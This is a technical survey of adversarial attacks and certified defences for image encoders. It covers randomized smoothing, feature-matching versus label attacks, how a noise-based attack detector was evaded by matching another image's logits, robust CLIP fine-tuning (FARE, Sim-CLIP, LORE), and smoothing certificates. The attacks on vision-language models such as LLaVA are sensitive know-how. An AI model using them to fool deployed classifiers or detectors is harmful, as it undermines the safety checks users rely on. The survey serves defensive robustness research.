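| Similarity to b | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Class chosen | a | a | b |

The feature attack turns the vector by more than a right angle but leaves both class scores unchanged, while the label attack changes the class by barely moving the vector. The feature attack would harm a different downstream task far more than the label attack would if that task used the third coordinate.

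The average feature is differentiable, unlike the winner of a vote, which also helps an attacker. This gives feature attacks no advantage over a good label attack, because the average class probability that SmoothAdv attacks is differentiable too. If a differentiable classifier sits on top of a smoothed encoder, an attacker can backpropagate a label loss through the classifier, the averaged feature and the noisy copies. As SmoothAdv does with class probabilities, the attacker should average the features before computing the label loss, because the deployed system works in that order.

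A feature attack can avoid randomness that enters after the encoder. For example, *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) defends vision-language models by randomizing the question instead of the image. A language model rephrases the question several times and splits each version into simpler questions, and the system combines the answers. This borrows the idea of smoothing but offers no certificate. Xu, Luo and Liu test the defence against an informed attacker by maximizing the expected task loss over the random rephrasings and splits.

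With LLaVA and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the defended model's accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet-D was 57% under the standard attack and 53% under the strongest of these averaged attacks. The undefended model's accuracy was 25% under the standard attack. As in Cohen and colleagues' appendix, the averaged attacks compute each loss separately and then average the losses, although the deployed system votes across rephrasings. The defence may therefore be weaker than these figures suggest. LLaVA's image encoder does not receive the question, so an attack on the image feature would need no averaging over rephrasings and would be a useful further test.

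### Deceiving a detector that uses noise

Feature objectives have a clearer advantage against defences that inspect a network's internal values. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and found that imitating the features of an ordinary image was effective against many of the defences that try to detect attacks.

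One of the thirteen was a detector that Roth and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It adds noise to the input and watches the logits, which are the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The detector relies on the idea that noise disturbs the scores of attacked images more than those of natural ones. Write z_i for the logit of class i, and let y be the predicted class. For every other class i, the detector computes

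E[ z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + [ z_y(x) − z_i(x) ]

The first term is the average lead of class i over the predicted class under noise, and is normally negative. The second is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise. If noise doesn't change the scores, the terms cancel. If their sum exceeds a threshold for any class, the detector rejects the input.

Standard label attacks fail this test for opposite reasons. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss after the class has changed, so the wrong class gets an abnormally large margin and the second term is too big. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the prediction, so the first term is too big. Averaging a standard label attack over noise fixes the first term but still produces too much confidence.

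For attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the detector's original evaluation claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image x_t from another class and used projected gradient descent to copy its logits, minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The copied image favours the wrong class by an ordinary margin, so the second term looks normal. This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one noise distribution and 10% when it used ten. Using ten makes the detector easier to evade because its thresholds must be looser to avoid extra false alarms on clean images.

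Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching objective over noise, which also makes the logits of the noisy copies resemble those of the ordinary image. The classifier was still wrong every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images.

The original evaluation had already included a label attack averaged over noise, which had little success. Accounting for the randomness in the gradients was not enough, and the objective also had to change. This is strong evidence for feature matching against detectors, but the attack matches logits, which are class scores, so it is much closer to a label attack than an attack on a general-purpose encoder would be. Tramèr and colleagues also expect the attack to fail if the detector uses a robustly trained classifier, because earlier work found it hard to make one image match another's logits in such models.

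### Where label attacks did better

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that adds noise to features. The encoder learns to return a mean and a spread for each feature coordinate. At test time, the system draws 100 random feature vectors from this distribution, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, it rejects the image unless at least 33 of the 100 votes agree.

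This defence adds noise after the encoder, so it is not the smoothed encoder f̂, and the certificates for Gaussian noise on the input do not apply. But it does average over random features, and the paper that introduced it attacks it through both features and labels.

Addepalli and colleagues report that A1 was the strongest of the attacks they designed specifically for the defence, leaving 69.71% accuracy on accepted images. A1 is a targeted feature attack. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the encoder's outputs for the attacked image and for an image from a target class. The team ran it with a random image from each of the ten classes and reported the worst case. A2 does the same with the squared distance between mean features, while A3 and A4 maximize the divergence and the squared distance, respectively, from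 the clean image's features.

All the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the figures below are percentages for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy on accepted images | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: match a target, divergence | 58.5 | 69.7 | 20.5 |
| A2: match a target, squared distance | 59.2 | 71.6 | 19.3 |
| A3: leave the clean feature, divergence | 62.7 | 74.6 | 17.2 |
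| A4: leave the clean feature, squared distance | 62.9 | 74.9 | 16.6 |
| Projected gradient descent on the label | 53.3 | 67.4 | 20.5 |
| Worst case over six label attacks | 50.4 | 55.4 | 33.1 |

Maximizing the distance from the clean feature was the weakest of these approaches. It left accuracy on accepted images about five points higher than A1 did, though part of A1's advantage may come from its ten attempts per image. Between A1 and A3, the attack's direction mattered more than the choice of distance, since switching from divergence to squared distance changed the result by less than two points in either pair.

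A single label attack beat all four feature attacks on both accuracy measures. It tied with A1 on the share of images the system accepted and got wrong, but it left fewer images both accepted and correct (42.4% against 47.2%). The ensemble did much better still, but its figures count an image as wrong if any of the six attacks gets a wrong answer accepted, so it too benefits from repeated attempts. Even so, an evaluation that stopped at A1 would have put accuracy on accepted images at about 70%, when known label attacks could reduce it to about 55%.

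The training method probably contributed to this result. Addepalli and colleagues penalized the divergence between the encoder's outputs for clean and attacked images, which A3 is designed to increase. When they removed this penalty, accuracy on accepted images under the six label attacks fell from 56.2% to 41.9% on the full test set. The defence was therefore trained to resist movement in feature space, and an attacker who only needs to cross a class boundary can succeed with less movement.

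Averaging over noise did not help the attacker here. Accuracy on accepted images was 65.7% under a standard attack with one draw of noise per step, and between 66.6% and 67.1% when the attack averaged gradients over 10, 50 or 100 draws. SmoothAdv, by contrast, needed many draws. The results probably differ because this defence adds noise just before a small final classifier, so the noise does not pass through the deep, strongly nonlinear part of the network.

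### Choosing the objective for the claim

Tramèr and colleagues say that any attack objective should be consistent, so that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. An attacker who perfectly optimizes an inconsistent objective can still fail. The average loss in Cohen and colleagues' appendix is inconsistent, as perturbation A showed.

Whether a feature objective is consistent depends on the claim being tested. If a defender claims that the cosine similarity between f̂(x′) and f(x) stays above some value, the attacker has to lower that similarity. A label attack tests this claim poorly, because the class can change while the similarity stays high, or stay the same while the similarity falls sharply. The feature objective is also the natural choice for an encoder whose later uses are unknown, although the result then measures movement in feature space rather than failure on any particular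 task.

If the claim concerns class accuracy and the attacker knows the classifier, a label attack through the whole defence should come first, because distance from the clean feature is an inconsistent objective. Matching the feature of an image from another class is a better substitute than distance, since a perfect match makes any classifier that uses only that feature return the other image's class. But perfect matches are rare within a small perturbation budget, and the attacker may use much of that budget on coordinates that don't affect the classifier.

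Targeted matching is still worth running alongside label attacks when a defence rejects unusual inputs or when the label loss gives poor gradients. The evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails, and should either fix the noise or use enough draws that repeated attempts do not succeed by chance. Addepalli and colleagues fixed the noise vectors because even a clean image will eventually be rejected if a random defence classifies it often enough.

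## Training encoders to keep noisy and attacked features near clean ones

The distance that an attacker maximizes can also serve as a training loss. In adversarial feature training, each step runs an attack that searches for the small perturbation that moves an image's feature furthest from the clean reference. The trainer then updates the encoder's weights to shrink that distance. Noise-consistency training replaces the attack with random noise and pulls the noisy image's feature towards the clean one. A smoothed encoder's certificate depends on how the encoder behaves under noise, so the two methods may not improve the certificate equally.

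### Training against a feature attack

*Robust CLIP* is the standard example of adversarial feature training. In it, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced FARE, short for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings. Let f₀ be the original CLIP image encoder with its weights frozen, and f_θ a copy with trainable weights θ. FARE works on CLIP's raw features, whose lengths vary. Its loss for an image x is

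L(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

FARE approximates the maximum with ten steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts θ to lower the loss. It makes two passes through ImageNet without using the labels, and uses about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training.

The frozen reference keeps attacked features near clean ones. It also keeps the new encoder near the old one, because the permitted perturbations include δ = 0. If the loss reached zero, f_θ would return the original features on clean images, and a language model trained on those features could then use the new encoder without retraining. The frozen reference also rules out the useless solution of returning the same vector for every image.

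The basic idea predates CLIP. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes an earlier model, the smooth encoder, whose training perturbs each input to change its representation as much as possible and then penalizes the change.

FARE's immediate predecessor was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023. TeCoA alters labeled ImageNet photographs to make CLIP misclassify them, and trains the image encoder to classify the altered images correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues object that this loss involves only the ImageNet class names, so features can shift badly relative to other texts. The loss also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a feature's length, while systems such as LLaVA use the raw features.

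Their theorem explains why staying close to f₀ preserves CLIP's abilities. For any text feature t,

|cos(f_θ(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 ‖f_θ(x) − f₀(x)‖ / (length of the longer feature)

Dividing both image features by the length of the longer one divides the distance between them by the same number. Stretching the shorter feature to length 1 then moves it by at most this new distance, so the two unit-length features are at most twice that distance apart, which gives the factor of 2. Their cosine similarities with t differ by at most the distance between them.

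If the new feature differs from the old by 10% of the longer one's length, every image-text similarity changes by at most 0.2. Two similarities could shift in opposite directions, so the theorem guarantees that the classification stays the same only if the top class leads by more than 0.4. The same algebra holds with f_θ(x + δ) in place of f_θ(x), so a small worst-case loss also limits how far an attack can shift the similarities. But ten gradient steps may miss the worst perturbation, so this limit is not a certificate.

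In tests with LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues averaged the scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The encoders had trained with a budget of 4/255:

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 26.3 |

Most of FARE's advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. When another multimodal model, OpenFlamingo, used encoders trained at 2/255, FARE did slightly worse than TeCoA under the 4/255 attack (11.9 against 13.3).

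### Changing the reference or limiting the drift

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity and dropped the frozen reference. The current encoder processes both the clean and the attacked image, and training raises the similarity of the two features. An encoder that returned the same vector for every image would now have a perfect score. To prevent this collapse, Sim-CLIP averages two copies of the loss. One copy treats the clean feature c as a constant when computing gradients, and the other does the same with the attacked feature p:

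−½ [ cos(p, constant c) + cos(c, constant p) ]

As written, this formula cannot prevent collapse. The first term gives the gradient through p and the second gives the gradient through c, so their sum is half the ordinary gradient of −cos(p, c). SimSiam, the 2021 method by Chen and He that popularized the technique, breaks the symmetry by adding a small prediction network to one side, but Sim-CLIP's formula has no such network. A more likely protection against collapse is that training starts from CLIP's weights and runs for only two epochs at a low learning rate.

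It is also unclear whether Sim-CLIP's inner attack uses labels. Hossain and Imteaj say they discard the labels, but their attack formula maximizes a classification loss on the true label. If they ran the attack as written, Sim-CLIP combines a label-based attack with a feature-matching update.

Hossain and Imteaj report better results for Sim-CLIP than for FARE. When LLaVA captioned COCO photographs attacked at 4/255, it scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. But Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 40.9 for FARE with the same dataset, language model and attack budget. FARE's clean scores also differ, at 119.4 in Hossain and Imteaj's evaluation and 102.4 in Schlarmann and colleagues', but the attack lowered its score by 36 points in the first and 62 in the second. Hossain and Imteaj's attack was probably weaker, so Sim-CLIP's lead needs confirmation under a stronger one.

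Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, kept FARE's loss and its frozen reference. They found that FARE became unstable with large budgets: at 8/255 and 10/255, accuracy on clean images dropped sharply early in training. LORE therefore minimizes the same loss under an explicit limit on how far clean features may drift:

‖f_θ(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖f₀(x)‖²

A small second network enforces the limit by setting a penalty weight for each image. Training alternates between several encoder steps, which reduce FARE's loss plus the weighted excess drift, and one step of the second network, which raises the weight for images whose drift exceeds the limit. A penalty with one fixed weight gave a worse trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy.

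The limit guarantees that no image-text similarity changes by more than 2√ρ on a clean image. At ρ = 0.1, a value that Khodabandeh and colleagues use, this is 0.63, which is too loose to protect a classification. The case for LORE therefore rests on its experiments. For a small CLIP encoder trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, these are the average accuracies, in percent, on 13 other datasets:

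| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 44.7 | 37.2 | 18.2 |
| LORE | 50.2 | 42.2 | 22.5 |

The gap was wider for the smallest version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, when the training budget was 8/255. With LORE, ImageNet accuracy was 75.1% on clean images and 36.8% under a 4/255 attack, compared with 55.1% and 30.0% with FARE. In theory, the constraint cannot lower the best achievable attacked loss, because it only excludes some encoders. Khodabandeh and colleagues attribute the gain to the constraint steering the optimizer away from poor local minima.

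### Adding noise stability to a frozen encoder

FARE, Sim-CLIP and LORE add no Gaussian noise in training. Xia and colleagues train only for noise. They leave the encoder frozen because retraining it could require realigning the large model that depends on it. Instead, they add a module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, which has one network before the encoder and one after it.

The first network is a denoiser P with about 10 million parameters. It receives the noisy image x + η and returns a cleaner one. With f as the frozen encoder, its loss is

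L_P = 1 − E[ cos( f(P(x + η)), f(x) ) ] + λ₁ E‖x − P(x + η)‖

The cosine term pulls the denoised image's feature towards the clean reference, and the last term pulls its pixels towards the clean image.

The second network, the mapper M, corrects the feature that comes out of the encoder. If z is the feature of the denoised image, the corrected feature is z + M(z, σ). This is a residual design, which means that the network computes only the correction. Its loss is

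L_M = 1 − E[ cos( z + M(z, σ), f(x) ) ] + λ₂ L_stats + λ₃ L_id

L_stats penalizes the squared differences between corrected and clean features in the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. Cosine similarity ignores a feature's length, so this term helps keep the features in the right range for the downstream model. L_id is the squared length of the correction when the mapper's noise setting is zero, so it penalizes changes to noise-free features.

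Training has two stages:

1. For each image, compute the clean feature and draw eight noise vectors. Denoise and encode the eight noisy copies, compute L_P and update only the denoiser.
2. Pass new noisy copies through the trained denoiser and the encoder, add the mapper's correction, compute L_M and update only the mapper.

Neither stage needs labels. For the certification experiments, Xia and colleagues trained on 5,000 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The ImageNet tests used other photographs from the same classes, so they don't show how well the module handles classes it wasn't trained on.

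For each image, the cosine term equals 2(1 − S(x)), so lowering it raises the noise-similarity score S(x), which in turn raises the feature cosine bound, the certified lower limit on the cosine similarity between an attacked image's smoothed feature and the clean reference. For the certificate to apply, the defender must rescale each corrected feature to length 1 before averaging, because the mapper's output may have a different length.

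Xia and colleagues tested the two networks separately on a CLIP encoder at σ = 0.5. They describe the results as feature-wise, but the figures are certified accuracies for ImageNet classification, in percent, with a small trained classifier on top of the encoder:

| Module | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.00 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
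| Mapper only | 52.1 | 42.9 | 34.2 | 29.8 | 0.62 |
| Denoiser only | 70.1 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 46.7 | 0.73 |
| Both | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 0.82 |

The mapper and the denoiser partly duplicate each other. The mapper adds 0.28 to the average radius on its own but only 0.09 when used with the denoiser. At radius 1.00, the denoiser alone achieves most of the full module's accuracy.

This ablation removes whole networks rather than single loss terms, so it doesn't show how much of the denoiser's benefit comes from matching features instead of pixels. Some evidence comes from classifiers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) notes that denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, worked better when the denoiser learned to preserve the classifier's predictions than to restore pixels. The feature term in L_P applies the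 same idea to an encoder.

### Noise training for certified classifiers

Other researchers train the encoder to give consistent features under noise, then train a classifier on top. *RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022) starts from contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered versions of one image similar and those of different images dissimilar. It adds noise to one of the two versions, trains a classifier on noisy images, and classifies each test image by a vote over noisy copies of it. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.9% accuracy on clean images and 77.8% under a projected gradient descent attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

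Pang and colleagues argue that contrastive learning makes an encoder less sensitive to small changes in general. But the loss is an average over random changes, so it can be low even if the encoder is still sensitive in a few harmful directions. The 77.8% they report is accuracy under attack, which does not certify robustness.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) brings noisy and clean features together in small steps. It uses a sequence of noise levels from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The method adds the same noise vector to an image at two neighbouring levels and trains the encoder to give both versions similar features, treating the less noisy feature as a constant. Over many such pairs, the heavily noisy feature moves towards the clean one. The method has no frozen encoder to prevent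 collapse, so it also trains the encoder to keep an image's features apart from those of other images in the batch.

The second stage uses labels. It trains the network to classify noisy images correctly, to agree with itself on two noisy copies of an image, and to be confident. The certificates therefore concern the predicted class, not the feature. The following table gives certified accuracies on 500 ImageNet images, in percent:

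| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 56.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser before a classifier | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| Representation consistency, largest model | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

A smaller version of the model reached 45.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, it took 6 seconds to certify each image, while the diffusion denoiser took almost four minutes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feature stage from that of the label stage, but Lei and colleagues struggled to train the network on the label stage alone, and it converged smoothly when the feature stage came first.

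Hedayatnia and colleagues put an attacker back into noise training. They study classifiers that receive images from a diffusion denoiser, which estimates the noise in one step and subtracts it. If ζ is the noise in units of σ and ζ̂ is the denoiser's estimate, the denoised image is

x + σ(ζ − ζ̂)

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus the estimation error, and it may never have been trained on such images. During fine-tuning, the method draws a noise vector, alters it to increase the classifier's loss on the correct label, denoises the image with this noise added, and trains the classifier on the result. The main experiments use one gradient step per image.

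The method's attack on the noise is equivalent to an attack on the image, because changing ζ by Δ gives x + σ(ζ + Δ), which is the same as shifting the image by σΔ and leaving the noise alone. The method is close to SmoothAdv with a single noise draw and a denoiser in the loop, and its objective is a label objective. In the ImageNet experiments, the step changes each noise coordinate by 0.05 standard deviations. At σ = 0.5, this shifts each image coordinate by about six intensity levels, which gives an ℓ2 length of almost 10 on a 224 by 224 colour image, more than three times the largest radius tested.

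The attack raised certified ImageNet accuracy from 59% to 64% at radius 1.0 and from 22% to 29% at radius 3.0, compared with fine-tuning on randomly noised and denoised images. The test used only 100 images, so the difference at radius 2.0 (40% against 39%) is a single image and means little. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv was still slightly ahead at radius 0.5, but the new method led at radii 0.75 and 1.0.

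### Which training helps a certificate

The feature cosine bound depends on the encoder only through S(x), which is computed from noisy copies of the clean image. Adversarial feature training can improve the bound only if it also makes the encoder more stable under noise.

Xia and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. They asked LLaVA to classify 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with and without Gaussian noise, using three different encoders. The noise level was probably σ = 0.25, as in the rest of the experiment. The last column adds smoothing and the module, which they had trained for the original encoder and reused unchanged. Figures are accuracies in percent:

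| Encoder | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Noisy, with smoothing and module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 80.4 | 12.0 | 89.8 |
| FARE | 93.4 | 72.8 | 20.6 | 91.8 |
| TeCoA | 88.2 | 59.2 | 29.0 | 86.8 |

Both adversarially trained encoders lost more accuracy than the original, so robustness to small attacks did not bring robustness to noise in this test. The results on other tasks are less clear. In captioning, the original encoder and FARE each lost 23 points under noise, and TeCoA lost 30. In question answering, the original lost 10 points, FARE 11 and TeCoA 6, but TeCoA started from only 38% and the test had just 100 questions.

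The size of the noise probably explains this. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector is about 16 times as long as the longest perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, whatever the size of the image. FARE and TeCoA train the encoder on a small region around each image, and almost all the noisy copies lie far outside it.

An encoder could have a high S(x) and still give low accuracy under noise. LLaVA's language model learned to use the original encoder's features, so it could misread both the clean and noisy features of a different encoder, even if they are close to each other. Xia and colleagues give a similar explanation for why FARE and TeCoA do badly under attack even though their features stay fairly close to the clean reference. The noise test suggests that these encoders would need extra help to get good label certificates, but it does not show that their feature cosine bounds would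 be lower than the original's. Measuring S(x) for all three would settle this, but Xia and colleagues give certified radii only for encoders without adversarial training.

### Putting the attack and the noise in one objective

The two kinds of training fit into a single objective. The inner step attacks the smoothed encoder, and the outer step brings the result back to the frozen clean reference:

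minimize over θ: E_x [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f̂_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]

where f̂_θ is the smoothed version of f_θ. With σ = 0 there is no noise, and this is FARE's loss. With ε = 0 there is no attacker, and the objective becomes a form of noise consistency. To match the certificate, the budget ε should limit the ℓ2 length.

A trainer would probably replace the distance of the mean with the mean of distances, which is never smaller and can work with one noise draw per step. Because δ = 0 is within the budget, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on noisy copies of the clean image. If features have length 1 and the true worst-case mean of distances is 0.4, the noise-similarity score measured against f₀(x) is at least 0.9.

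No published work appears to have trained an encoder on this combined objective. SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues, has the same structure but uses labels. The defence of Addepalli and colleagues is also close. It penalises divergence between clean and attacked features and trains the predictions with and without random sampling to agree, but its randomness enters only after the encoder.

The combination may or may not improve feature certificates. SmoothAdv produced better label certificates than training on noisy images alone, which is a reason to expect a gain, but noise-consistency training already targets S(x) directly. Adding an attacker would also make the encoder fit harder examples, which could either help S(x) on new images or take capacity away from it.

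The combination would also take a lot of computation. FARE needs about 11 forward and backward passes per image, ten for the attack and one for the update. Using eight noise draws at each step would raise this to 88. A fair experiment would give plain noise-consistency training the same amount of computation and compare S(x) on images that were in neither encoder's training data.

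## Certificates that compare two smoothed outputs

The feature cosine bound of Xia and colleagues compares the smoothed feature of an attacked input, f̂(x′), with the unsmoothed clean reference f(x). Several older certificates instead compare f̂(x′) with f̂(x), two outputs of the same averaged function. Gaussian averaging limits how fast that function can change, whatever the encoder.

### How far an averaged feature can move

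Let v be a direction of length 1 in input space and J the matrix of derivatives of f̂. Stein's lemma gives the rate at which the smoothed feature changes as the input moves along v:

J v = E[ f(x + η) · ⟨η, v⟩ ] / σ²

Each feature f(x + η) has length 1, so the average on the right can't be longer than the mean of |⟨η, v⟩|. The inner product ⟨η, v⟩ is the component of the noise along v. It is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, and its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² gives

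‖J v‖ ≤ √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.798/σ

The smoothed feature therefore moves at most L = 0.798/σ times as far as the input. A function with such a limit is called L-Lipschitz. At σ = 0.5, L is about 1.596, so a perturbation of length 0.25 moves the smoothed feature by at most 0.399. Two smoothed features are at most 2 apart, so this bound is about a fifth of the possible range.

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved this result by rotating the coordinates so that v lies along one axis. The resulting constant doesn't depend on the image size or the number of feature coordinates. They point out that a more obvious proof uses the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with the size of the input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that proof's constant would be nearly 500 times larger.

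### Certifying the nearest prototype

Pautov and colleagues apply the constant to few-shot classification, in which a system learns each new class from a handful of examples. The system averages the features of each class's examples to get a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Pautov and colleagues smooth only the new image's feature.

Let c₁ be the nearest prototype and c₂ a rival. The boundary between them is the plane halfway between the two, and its distance from f̂(x) is

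γ = ( ‖f̂(x) − c₂‖² − ‖f̂(x) − c₁‖² ) / ( 2‖c₁ − c₂‖ )

The smoothed feature can't cross this boundary until the input has moved by γ/L, or about 1.25σγ. For example, if the prototypes c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and f̂(x) has inner products of 0.7 and 0.2 with them, then γ = 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.22.

The published theorem needs two corrections. One is that it divides by 2‖c₁ − c₂‖², although the paper's derivation gives the unsquared length. Squaring the length overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

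The theorem also uses only the second-closest prototype, whose boundary may not be the closest. Suppose f̂(x) has inner products of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.39 with three unit-length prototypes c₁, c₂ and c₃, and c₁ lies 0.2 from c₂ but 1.0 from c₃. The boundary with c₂, the second-closest prototype, is 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 away, but the boundary with c₃ is only 0.11/1.0 = 0.11 away. With more than two classes, a valid certificate therefore has to use the smallest γ across all the rival prototypes.

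Sampling error inflates the estimated distances to the prototypes. Pautov and colleagues remove this bias by using two independent averages, as an attacker can when targeting the distance of the mean. They tested the method on 500 images from each of three few-shot benchmarks, with σ = 1.0 by default. With up to 500,000 noisy copies per image, the procedure could not confidently identify the closest prototype for 1.2% to 3.8% of images. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 copies.

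### RetrievalGuard's tighter bound

The Lipschitz bound is a straight line, so it eventually exceeds 2 and becomes useless. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, derived a curve that levels off at 2:

‖f̂(x′) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ 2 · ( 2Φ( ‖δ‖/2σ ) − 1 )

The noisy copies of x and x′ form two Gaussian clouds, which overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. The overlapping part contributes the same features to both averages, so any difference between the averages comes from the rest. The non-overlapping share of each cloud is 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, which is 19.7% at σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25. In the worst case, the encoder maps this share to one unit vector for x and to the opposite vector for x′, and the averages differ by twice 19.7%, or 0.395.

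At σ = 0.5 the two bounds compare as follows:

| Perturbation length | Lipschitz bound | RetrievalGuard's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.399 | 0.395 |
| 0.50 | 0.798 | 0.766 |
| 1.00 | 1.596 | 1.365 |
| 2.00 | 3.192 | 1.909 |

Wu and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that the curve can't be lowered for encoders in general. The encoder f(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, and its smoothed version is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed values at 0.125 and −0.125 are 0.197 and −0.197. They differ by 0.395, exactly as much as the bound allows for inputs 0.25 apart. A certificate can improve on this curve only by using information about the particular encoder or input.

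RetrievalGuard certifies image search. A search counts as correct if the nearest gallery image belongs to the same class as the query. Let d be the distance from the query's smoothed feature to the nearest gallery feature of another class, minus the distance to the nearest one of its own class. If the query's feature moves by less than d/2, the search stays correct, which gives a certified radius of

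2σ · Φ⁻¹( 1/2 + d/8 )

The gap d can't exceed 2, so the radius never exceeds about 1.35σ. Wu and colleagues also subtract an allowance for sampling error from d, which reduces the radius further. With 128-dimensional features and a failure probability of 1%, they subtract about 0.07 when they use 100,000 noisy copies per image and about 0.22 when they use 10,000.

They tested the method on 120,053 product photographs. At σ = 1, about 4% of queries that returned the right class failed to get a certificate with 100,000 copies, and 14% failed with 10,000. Using 100,000 copies took about three minutes per image. Encoders trained on noisy images gave more certified retrievals at every noise level than encoders trained only on clean ones.

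### Using the direction of the boundary

A feature can move in many directions, but only movement towards a rival prototype changes the decision. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, use this to improve the certificate of Pautov and colleagues. A speaker-recognition system stores one prototype per enrolled speaker and matches a new recording to the nearest. For prototypes of length 1, Korzh and colleagues define

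φ = 1/2 + ⟨f̂(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / ( 2‖c₁ − c₂‖ )

φ is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so Φ⁻¹(φ) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The boundary lies at φ = 1/2, where Φ⁻¹ is zero, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(φ).

Korzh and colleagues report a marginal improvement in certified accuracy over the earlier method on the VoxCeleb recordings. The improvement may be small because the gain in radius is large only for inputs far from the boundary. For unit-length prototypes, φ equals (1 + γ)/2. At γ = 0.2 both methods give a radius of about 0.25σ, while at γ = 0.8 the new radius is 1.28σ and the old one is 1.00σ. The comparison is also uncertain because they print the earlier formula with the mistaken square. They also consider only the two closest prototypes, so their certificate needs the same check against every rival.

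They found that smoothing a classifier's class probabilities gives larger radii than smoothing the features. For an encoder that is unaffected by noise and always returns exactly c₁, with a rival perpendicular to c₁, the radius is 0.89σ with Pautov and colleagues' method, 0.92σ with RetrievalGuard's and 1.05σ with the speaker-recognition method. A smoothed classifier has a radius of about 3.8σ when its votes on 100,000 noisy copies of the input all agree. The vote can be nearly unanimous even when the features of different classes are only moderately far apart, but voting requires a fixed list of classes.

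The speaker certificate covers identification among enrolled speakers, but not verification, in which a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It also holds only for small changes to one recording, so a new recording of the same speaker needs its own certificate.

### Taking a centre instead of an average

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average of the noisy outputs with the centre, f̄(x), of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. The outputs can be features, images or boxes drawn around faces, as long as the distance d between them is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

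Suppose a ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs of every x′ within the attack budget. The smallest ball for x′ has a radius of at most R, because the ball around f̄(x) already holds enough of those outputs. The two balls together hold more than the whole distribution, so they must share a point. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the centres is at most

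d( f̄(x), f̄(x′) ) ≤ 2R

The defender finds R using Cohen and colleagues' result on how fast a probability can fall as the input changes. If a ball contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs at x, it will still contain at least half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of x of length ε. At σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25 this share is 69.1%, so R is the radius of the ball around the centre that contains 69.1% of the noisy outputs. A real certificate uses a slightly larger share to allow for sampling error.

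Finding the exact centre is NP-complete for a general distance. Kumar and Goldstein instead return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the bound from 2R to 3R. If the encoder's outputs have length 1, the returned output does too, unlike an average.

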